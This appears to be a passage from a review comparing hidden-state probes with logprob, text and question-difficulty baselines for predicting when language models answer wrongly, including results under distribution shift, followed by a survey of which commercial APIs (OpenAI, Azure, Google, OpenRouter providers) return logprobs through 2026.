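More inputs don't always make a stronger baseline. For Qwen on multiple-choice questions, the probability and sampling block alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the 0.820 for all five blocks together. Measured against that single block, the gain from hidden states was 0.023 instead of 0.029.

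The gain also depends on the probe. A small neural network modeled on SAPLMA added only 0.0045 on the same questions, with an interval that included zero, although many of its training runs had not converged. On open recall, Li, Ma and Wang turned each identifier into a separate sentence about whether it exists and read the hidden states from that sentence. This raised the AUROC of the probe alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe to everything visible in the output rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

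Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and ran at reduced numerical precision, and both tasks come from the same field. The baseline does not include semantic entropy, and the experiments measure ranking but not calibration. Li, Ma and Wang specified the main Qwen analysis before looking at the labels, but they class the Llama results as non-confirmatory. They also found that their code had mishandled infinite logprobs in almost all of Qwen's recall answers. Recomputing the affected features changed the gains to 0.0028 on open recall and 0.0273 on multiple choice.

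### Question difficulty

The gap between hidden states and logprobs can look much larger early in an answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question was a logic puzzle with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. A probe read hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test covered only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. On 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a classifier given the mean and lowest logprob of the same 48 tokens.

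In previous versions of the study, the cut-off came later, and the probe read everything before the line that announces the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one.

But a probe can also do well by recognizing hard questions. On the same 412 answers, the number of proof steps and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Adding these two measures to the logprobs reduced the gain from hidden states to 0.073 (interval −0.014 to 0.162), down from 0.243.

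Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles, with the analysis fixed in advance and six facts about each question in the baseline. The logprobs alone had an AUROC of 0.530, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.153. With the question facts included, the baseline rose to 0.681 and the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. That is about 17% of the remaining gap, close to the shares in Li, Ma and Wang's experiments, but with so few wrong answers the true gain could be zero or twice as large. One of the six facts was the correct option, which a real user wouldn't know, but Kirin included it because the hidden states already contained it. A similar test on 2,000 school arithmetic problems showed a gain of 0.059, also with an interval that included zero.

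Part of the drop from the first result comes from a fix to the method. Earlier versions used PCA to compress the hidden states and the baseline features together. Because there were 24,576 hidden-state numbers and only a handful of baseline features, the compression kept almost nothing of the baseline features. The "combined" detector was in effect a probe on hidden states alone, so the reported gain was the difference between two separate detectors. The new version compresses only the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang's stacking avoids this problem because each block of features contributes one score, whatever its size.

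Difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's scores, because when it compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so this signal was also visible in the text. Kirin also tested a baseline that used the finished answers, their logprobs and the agreement among four answers to the same question. Adding the early probe to this baseline didn't measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept. The probe's remaining advantage is that its score is available sooner.

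Di Cicco's probe for code reads only the prompt. Prompt length explained little of its success, but the problems came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and the baseline didn't include the tier, the problem's text or any logprobs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much hidden states would add for a user who can read the problem.

A user deciding whether to trust an answer can reasonably count a hard question against it. Difficulty needs to be in the baseline only when the aim is to find out what hidden states add, because much of it can be estimated from the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that detectors also often rely on shortcuts in the questions that raise their scores on existing benchmarks but don't carry over to other domains.

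### Long solutions and the form of the answer

Long written solutions offer many visible clues to whether the answer is wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from two layers at each step of a solution. For comparison, they trained decision trees on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, how many sentences it wrote and where the final answer appeared.

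| Detector | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Gain from adding the probe's score to the text features | 0.037 | 0.041 |

With so much data, the probe's lead of about 0.035 is clearly not noise. But it is below the 0.05 that the researchers had decided beforehand to require as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. The gains in the last row are 17% and 18% of the remaining gap. This baseline contains no logprobs, so the gain over a baseline with the full output may be smaller. On the other hand, for about half the solutions, a software error made the probe read an earlier step's hidden state instead of the last step's, which may have weakened the probe.

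Some of the probe's success came from the form of the problem and solution. Subhnil and colleagues removed the linear effect of five variables from the probe's scores: the solution's length, the problem's difficulty and source, the answer's length, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell to 0.729 for the smaller model and 0.722 for the larger one. The remaining signal must reflect something beyond those five variables, but it could be something else in the text.

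Answer format can also affect the labels. In an early version of Kirin's arithmetic test, the model could write at most 224 tokens, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading script could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions cut off by the limit, so a probe could have scored well by predicting solution length.

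The hidden states were less useful for finding where a solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues had the models continue each failed solution from many intermediate points. If almost no continuation succeeded after a certain step, they marked that step as the point of failure. They trained probes to find this point in 2,289 solutions from the smaller model. On average, the probes came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. A rule that always pointed to the same fraction of the solution's length did so 46.9% of the time. None of ten probes beat this rule, though averaging five probes beat it by 0.026 under one of two training settings. The labels are noisy because each depends on only 8 or 16 continuations per tested point, so the hidden states may contain more information than these probes could learn.

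Another test did include logprobs in the baseline. The task was to classify failures by whether the model couldn't solve the problem from the start or went wrong partway. A classifier on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.580 for the smaller model and 0.646 for the larger, below the best baselines at 0.618 and 0.666. The same classifier did better, at 0.667 and 0.721, when given the activations of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. White-box access therefore helped in this test only when the classifier used transcoder activations, and the researchers didn't test whether a random re-encoding of the same size would have helped as much.

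### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A flexible probe can also memorize the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this in studies of grammar. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. If a probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the hidden states represent.

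Li, Ma and Wang's recall task has a similar structure, because each identifier has a fixed label of existing or not existing. When they turned identifiers into separate sentences, about 93% to 94% of the test sentences also occurred in the training data. The probe's AUROC of 0.978 could therefore reflect memorized identifiers, the language model's knowledge of the catalog, or both.

A simpler control is to train a probe on randomly shuffled labels and test it on new data with real labels. Such a probe should do no better than chance, but Kirin found that it sometimes does better. In a separate task, where picking the best of several candidate answers by chance would score 0.28, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.33 and 0.42. Kirin could not find the cause. Every probe trained on real labels looked useful when compared with chance, but a probe on an early layer beat its own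 shuffled control by only 0.06 on the model's first pass through its layers and by 0.19 on the fourth.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some test sets are built in a way that makes detection easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the model only reads answers supplied in the prompt, one correct and one deliberately written to be wrong. On HaluEval, a widely used set of this kind, a measure of word similarity between answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. DRIFT, the paper's own probe on differences between layers, reached 0.96. When the model had to write its own answers to the same questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

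The most favorable result for hidden states came from HaluBench, a set of 500 answers to questions from several fields, half of them correct. With Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA and DRIFT both had an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with 0.76 for a logistic regression on summary statistics of the logprobs and 0.56 for the mean logprob alone. The detectors that scored 0.91 and 0.76 were all trained, so unlike the gap in Dong and colleagues' comparison, this gap of 0.15 can't be explained by only one signal having labels.

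It is still not a gain over the output's text and logprobs combined. In the results table, the word-similarity control has an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, slightly above the logprob detector, but a figure in the same paper puts it at about 0.50. Hussain and Kantarcioglu subtract this control's AUROC from a method's AUROC and distrust any result less than 0.05 above the control. This check is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how well a detector with text, logprobs and hidden states would perform. The labels also appear to come with the dataset, so the models were probably processing other systems' answers. Their logprobs may be less informative for those answers than for ones they generated themselves.

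On RAGTruth, where the task is to find claims that the source documents don't support, the choice of signal made little difference. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.46, DRIFT 0.47 and the logprob detector 0.52, all close to chance.

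## Tests on new datasets, benchmarks and programming languages

Developers train a detector on the labeled answers they have, but users ask other kinds of questions. This mismatch, called distribution shift, is a particular risk for probes because their weights may depend on quirks of the training data.

Liu and colleagues measured the loss in performance on new data using the random forests from their main comparison. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on CoQA, and vice versa. They also divided MMLU's 57 subjects into groups of 40 and 17, trained on one group and tested on the other. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs on the new data. The last two show how much hidden states add to the probability features, on new data and on familiar data.

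| Test data | Model | Best untrained score | Forest on probability features | Forest with hidden states added | Gain on new data | Gain on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.881 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
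| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.603 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| MMLU, 40 subjects | Gemma-7B | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.846 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| MMLU, 40 subjects | LLaMA2-7B | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| MMLU, 40 subjects | LLaMA3-8B | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.836 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| MMLU, 17 subjects | Gemma-7B | 0.721 | 0.755 | 0.804 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
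| MMLU, 17 subjects | LLaMA2-7B | 0.679 | 0.676 | 0.685 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| MMLU, 17 subjects | LLaMA3-8B | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.008 | 0.033 |

On the two question-answering datasets, Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B lost most of the gain from hidden states. Neither forest beat the best untrained score by more than 0.010 for these models, so training of any kind helped very little. LLaMA2-7B kept almost all of its gain, but the word-overlap labels may partly explain this, because a forest that learned to flag long answers on one dataset would also do well on the other.

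On MMLU, where the labels are exact, Gemma-7B kept nearly all of its gain, and the other two models kept between a quarter and nine tenths of theirs. Each test group had only about 600 questions, so the individual figures are rough. Moving to new exam subjects is also a mild shift, because the format and possible answers stay the same.

### Probes against one simple score

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried many more combinations, with four open models and ten datasets that ranged from trivia and mathematics to film reviews. Their probes read the hidden state at the "exact answer tokens", such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well on data like their training data. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.92 on mathematics and 0.92 on Winobias, where the model has to work out which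 of two people a pronoun refers to. The lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, a score that needs no training, reached 0.75, 0.71 and 0.53 on the same three datasets.

Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another usually still had AUROCs above 0.5, but they rarely beat the lowest-logit score. When they did, the two datasets usually called for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

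Even this comparison favors the probes. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the new dataset, which a user without labels for that data couldn't do. They also reported either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which usually ranked wrong answers above right ones, counted as 0.7. An API customer could compute something close to their baseline from logprobs, but would first have to find the exact answer in the text, which Orgad and colleagues did with simple matching rules and a second language model.

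For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and varied how much the training data differed from the test data, while keeping the amount of training data constant. To calculate their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, they discard answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average quality of those that remain. A ratio of 1 means the uncertainty score does as well as a perfect ordering, 0 means it does no better than discarding answers at random, and a negative ratio means it does worse. The table gives results for SAPLMA on a middle layer, with sequence probability in the last row. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma is Gemma-2-9B.

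| Training data | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, other tasks | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
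| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, sequence probability beat the probe in every test on datasets the probe had not been trained on. For Gemma, it also beat the probe on data from the probe's training dataset. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, and the probe was of much use only when its training data came from the same dataset as the test. The choice of training data does not affect sequence probability on answers of either length.

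These figures come from AlignScore, an automated measure of factual agreement with the reference, which may exaggerate the drop on long answers. When Stacey and colleagues scored the same kind of Llama probe with a model judge, its ratio on long answers fell from 0.33 to 0.14 when it was trained on several other datasets. With AlignScore, it fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

They also surveyed earlier papers on probes and found that 54% tested only one type of shift and 46% left out a strong untrained baseline. This helps explain why papers disagree on whether probes generalize well.

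### Models that judge their own programs

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. They then showed each program to the model that had written it and asked whether it was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. One can try to predict either whether the program passes its tests or whether the model's verdict on it is right. When the model rejects a broken program, for example, the program is wrong but the verdict is right. The verdicts were mediocre, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

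The grey-box score is the model's confidence, measured as the probability of its answer for verdicts and the probability of "Yes" for programs, as in P(True). The white-box score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt. Campos and colleagues tested both scores on a new benchmark, by moving between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and on a new programming language, using LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data. Each language row in the table is an average over either the three languages or the six pairings of a training language with a different test language.

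| Model | Training and test data | Verdict: confidence | Verdict: probe | Program: confidence | Program: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench only | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.650 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench only | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.648 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.815 | 0.697 |
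| Qwen3-Coder | Same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.759 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-Coder | New language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench only | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.598 | 0.478 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench only | 0.597 | 0.507 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.544 | 0.476 | 0.721 | 0.690 |
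| gpt-oss | Same language | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| gpt-oss | New language | 0.536 | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the probe scored 0.117 higher than confidence in the language it was trained on and 0.025 higher in a new one. On a new benchmark, the probe was close to chance and clearly worse than confidence. For gpt-oss's verdicts, the probe's score fell by 0.106 in a new language but was still much higher than confidence's. Confidence was more stable, but it was near chance in both languages.

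The design guarantees that the results for confidence barely change between the "same language" and "new language" rows, because both rows average over the same three test languages and Campos and colleagues fitted only a temperature for confidence. So the similar results don't show that confidence works equally well on all data. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the AUROC of confidence was 0.672 on LiveCodeBench but 0.555 on BigCodeBench.

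The probe's lead in predicting whether a program works also shrank in a new programming language, from 0.119 to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.163 to 0.002 for gpt-oss. Neither remaining lead is statistically significant. On a new benchmark, the probe ranged from 0.006 above confidence to 0.118 below it.

The comparison may understate how well confidence works for gpt-oss, because Campos and colleagues made the model answer immediately, and it normally reasons first. When they let it reason about 498 of the programs, the AUROC of its "Yes" probability rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and it used a median of about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

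### Finding the part of a hidden state that decides the answer

A probe can use any pattern that correlates with correctness in its training data, including patterns that have no effect on the model's answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that the part of a hidden state that causes the answer should predict correctness more reliably on new data. Searching for this part is called causal localization.

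The version for code works as follows. Suppose the model accepts program A and rejects program B. While the model processes the prompt for A, the researchers stop at one layer and replace part of the hidden state $h_A$ with the corresponding part of $h_B$:

$$h_{A \leftarrow B} = h_A + RR^\top(h_B - h_A)$$

The matrix $R$ has $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, so the replacement changes $h_A$ in only $k$ directions. The later layers then finish the computation. If the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", those directions control the verdict. Training adjusts $R$ so that such swaps produce the intended verdict as often as possible. Campos and colleagues used $k = 6$ and trained only on programs that the model had judged correctly.

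Two methods turn $R$ into a score. Counterfactual simulation copies the six-dimensional part from a new program's hidden state into the prompts of 16 other programs and measures how strongly the model's answers shift to the new program's verdict. If the model has a clear internal verdict on the new program, that verdict should carry over to most of the others. The value probe, which involves no copying, is a logistic regression on the six numbers $R^\top h$, trained to tell "Yes" from "No". Its score is higher the further its output is from 0.5.

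Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks with two kinds of shift each. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases. One task was to decide whether a price lay between two bounds. When the currency changed from dollars to another format, such as lira, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. The AUROC of the model's confidence in its first tokens fell from 0.793 to 0.631, so an untrained score can also get much worse when the questions change.

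Confidence remained competitive on some tasks. On longer prompts in an instruction-following task, the probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues also found that their methods had no clear advantage over confidence on MMLU, where the questions share little except their multiple-choice format. Their methods depend on knowing roughly which steps the model takes to solve a task, and nobody knows those steps for mixed exam questions.

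On code, causal localization helped in one of the settings Campos and colleagues tried. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new programming language, both causal methods averaged 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. The value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss's verdicts, neither causal method had a significant lead. Neither helped to predict whether programs work, and for gpt-oss the value probe was significantly worse at this than the best alternative. When transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, both scored below 0.5 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts.

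The value probe did as well as counterfactual simulation for Qwen3-Coder, so finding the right directions mattered more than the swapping done in the simulation. Value probes on six random dimensions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for probes on the learned directions.

But directions that control a verdict don't necessarily show whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, more than 90% of swaps produced the intended verdict, yet value probes on those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. The model may produce "Yes" in much the same way whether or not the program works.

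### Hard problems and bad programs

An AUROC for code usually pools programs from many problems, so a detector can score well by telling hard problems from easy ones. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, and a detector gives every program for the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every program for the hard one a score of 0.1. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, although it can't tell right programs from wrong ones within either problem. Within-problem AUROC, which compares right and wrong programs only for the same problem, would be 0.5.

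Campos and colleagues reported both measures. In one experiment they took the hidden state from three places: the prompt that asks for a verdict, the last token of the program as the model wrote it, and the last token of the original prompt, before the model wrote any code. The table shows how well each predicted whether a program works when the training and test data were in the same language.

| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
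|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of the original prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe with access only to the problem did as well on the pooled measure as one with access to the program. This agrees with the high AUROC that Di Cicco got from the prompt alone.

The gpt-oss results are more favorable to hidden states. Its probes reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, so they captured information about individual programs, but these figures fell to 0.61 and 0.62 in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, plain confidence had the highest within-problem AUROC of the methods in the main comparison, at 0.629.

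The advantage of causal localization also came mostly from differences between problems. In new programming languages, all three trained methods for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts had nearly the same within-problem AUROC, about 0.617. These detectors are therefore most useful for deciding which problems need thorough testing.

Campos and colleagues also used EigenScore to predict whether at least half of the programs generated for a problem would pass. EigenScore has no training data, so unsuitable training data can't explain why it performed at chance (0.504) for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench. Average confidence over the same programs reached 0.877.

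### From English to Arabic, and from one medical exam to another

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six open models on 772 TruthfulQA questions, in English and Arabic translation, and on HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. It trained the same small neural network on different groups of features. The hidden-state features were distances and similarities between the hidden states of successive layers, not the hidden states themselves, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary probes. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models and both directions of transfer.

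| Training and test data | Hidden-state features | Probability features |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, same language | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| TruthfulQA, new language | 0.556 | 0.578 |
| Same Arabic dataset | 0.680 | 0.608 |
| New Arabic dataset | 0.647 | 0.606 |

On average, the hidden-state features kept more than half of their lead on a new Arabic dataset but lost it in a new language. Results varied widely between models. When the detector was trained on English and tested on Arabic, the AUROC of the hidden-state features was 0.680 for Phi-4-mini and 0.324 for Silma, where the detector mostly ranked answers in the wrong order.

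The HalluScore results are especially noisy because the models got nearly every answer wrong. For Phi-4-mini, the reported F1 score implies that only about 9 of the 206 test answers were correct. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the features separately in each language before testing across languages, which requires a batch of answers in the new language but no labels.

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated three of these differences in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, including clinical notes and casual internet language. Four open models then judged whether each answer was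 correct.

A probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on the textbook style lost about 0.10 of AUROC in the other styles, but only 0.03 on new medical specialties. On two other exam datasets, it lost 0.12 and 0.21. They rewrote questions from the second dataset to look like MedQA questions and found that the way the questions were written didn't explain the larger loss. The probe may therefore have depended on something else about how the exams were built, such as the choice of wrong answers. The contrast between styles and datasets is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they picked the best layer separately for each style but used one fixed layer for the other datasets.

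On familiar data, the probe beat token entropy and agreement among repeated answers by 0.06 to 0.11, but it only matched the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked if the answer was correct. For this task, a user who had that probability would have gained little from hidden states, even on familiar data.

### Making probes more robust

More varied training data help. In the short-answer tests by Stacey and colleagues, training on several datasets instead of one for the same task raised the prediction-rejection ratio from 0.26 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.35 for Gemma, with no increase in the number of examples. Both ratios were still well below those for sequence probability.

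The choice of layer also matters more on new data. For Llama's short answers, a probe on the last layer scored only 0.09 lower than one on a middle layer when both were trained on data from the test dataset. When both were trained on a single different dataset for the same task, the gap was 0.38, and the last-layer probe did worse than random. A developer who tested only on familiar data would see little sign of this problem.

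A probe can also be combined with the output probabilities. One such hybrid, trained on several datasets, was the only trained method to beat sequence probability on new data for Llama's short answers, scoring 0.59 against 0.57. Its score fell to −0.14 when it was trained on only one dataset for the same task.

A probe with fewer inputs has less room to learn quirks of its training data, but having few inputs isn't enough on its own, as the poor results with six random dimensions show. Campos and colleagues also tested Linear Artificial Tomography, which reduces the hidden state to its position along a single direction. When predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's programs worked, its score fell by only 0.009 in a new programming language, while the full probe's fell by 0.088, leaving the two about level. However, the full probe did better when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench,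 scoring 0.656 compared with 0.580 for the single direction.

Liu and colleagues suggest retraining or recalibrating a detector on data from the new setting. Recalibration is often worthwhile, since Mishra and colleagues found the raw outputs of their probes severely miscalibrated. But rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order couldn't improve a probe's AUROC of 0.480. Reversing the order could raise Silma's AUROC from 0.324 to 0.676, but detecting that the order was wrong would require some labeled Arabic answers.

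Retraining the probes can help more. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still did well when trained and tested on each dataset separately, including datasets where probes trained on other data had failed. The hidden states still contained information about correctness, but extracting it required different weights. A developer with white-box access can therefore recover much of the lost performance, but needs new labeled answers for each new kind of question.

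## Records of what commercial APIs return

Customers of a commercial API can't retrain a probe because they don't receive hidden states. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat endpoint, lists every field of a response, and in late 2026 none of them contained hidden states. One field can contain logprobs, depending on the model and its settings. Other companies have their own rules, and some changed them during 2026, often without an announcement.

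### A survey of 813 endpoints

The broadest count is in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, December 2025). Chauvin and colleagues used OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider, so a popular open model can have several. They sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints and got a valid reply from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned 5 per position, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20.

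The 23% is a share of endpoints, so a small open model that few people use counts as much as a company's flagship. Many of the endpoints that returned logprobs served open models, such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. A customer with suitable hardware could run those models directly and read their hidden states as well. The survey is therefore most informative about closed models. In 2025 it found logprobs for all of xAI's available models and for several of OpenAI's, including the GPT-4.1 series.

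A gateway can also hide what a provider offers. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens of GPT-4.1 output, while its own API still accepted them. Because this survey used one-token requests, it could have missed endpoints that would return logprobs for a longer answer.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in tokens that the customer doesn't see, then write the answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this they do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) supports logprobs only when the effort is "none", the default, and requesting them at any other setting produces an error.

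The table combines this rule with two 2026 OpenAI guides, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*. Its first row comes from the 2025 measurements by Chauvin and colleagues.

| Models | Can the customer turn reasoning off? | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | They have no reasoning stage | Yes |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | No |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Apparently, with reasoning off |
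| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No |

The fourth row includes the word "apparently" because OpenAI's GPT-6 guide tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless the effort is "none", which only implies that logprobs work at "none". For GPT-6.2 (last row), which came out in November 2026, OpenAI tells developers to omit the logprob settings altogether.

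OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and GPT-5.1 on April 1. After that, its customers will be able to get logprobs only from models with optional reasoning, and only with reasoning turned off. On a hard question, they will have to choose between using reasoning to get a better answer and getting token probabilities to help judge how far to trust the answer.

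User reports suggest that the feature is also less reliable than the documentation implies. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had turned reasoning off began to get server errors from GPT-5.2, which had returned logprobs until a few days before. Another user later tested four models, probably in spring 2026, since one of them, GPT-5.4, came out that March. The user didn't state the reasoning setting. All four models returned the logprob of each token they wrote. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when the user asked for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had started to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed with reasoning off.

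These errors affect only some scores. A customer limited to one listed token per position can still compute the sequence logprob, the mean and the minimum, but not the top-two margin or the entropy.

In the user report *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a GPT-4.1 model intermittently returned answers with an empty logprob field. In another, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents had to remove the logprobs when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

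Microsoft sells many of the same models through Azure, but its documentation is stricter about logprobs. In May 2026, Microsoft listed logprobs as unsupported on reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It noted that both can run without reasoning but made no exception for that setting.

### Google

On July 16, 2025, Google announced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. In the announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) explained how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token and recommended using the logprobs as a measure of confidence. For example, a developer could send a classification to a human reviewer if the top two logprobs were close, or accept it only if the top probability exceeded 90%. Google Cloud's API reference similarly describes a low logprob as a possible sign of a false answer.

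Access was already uneven before then. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a forum thread from the period of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, one user reached a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread about Gemini 2.5, a user who had relied on logprobs for almost a year reported that they had worked only through Vertex AI for a time, then through both of Google's interfaces, then through neither. Another user later got logprobs to work again.

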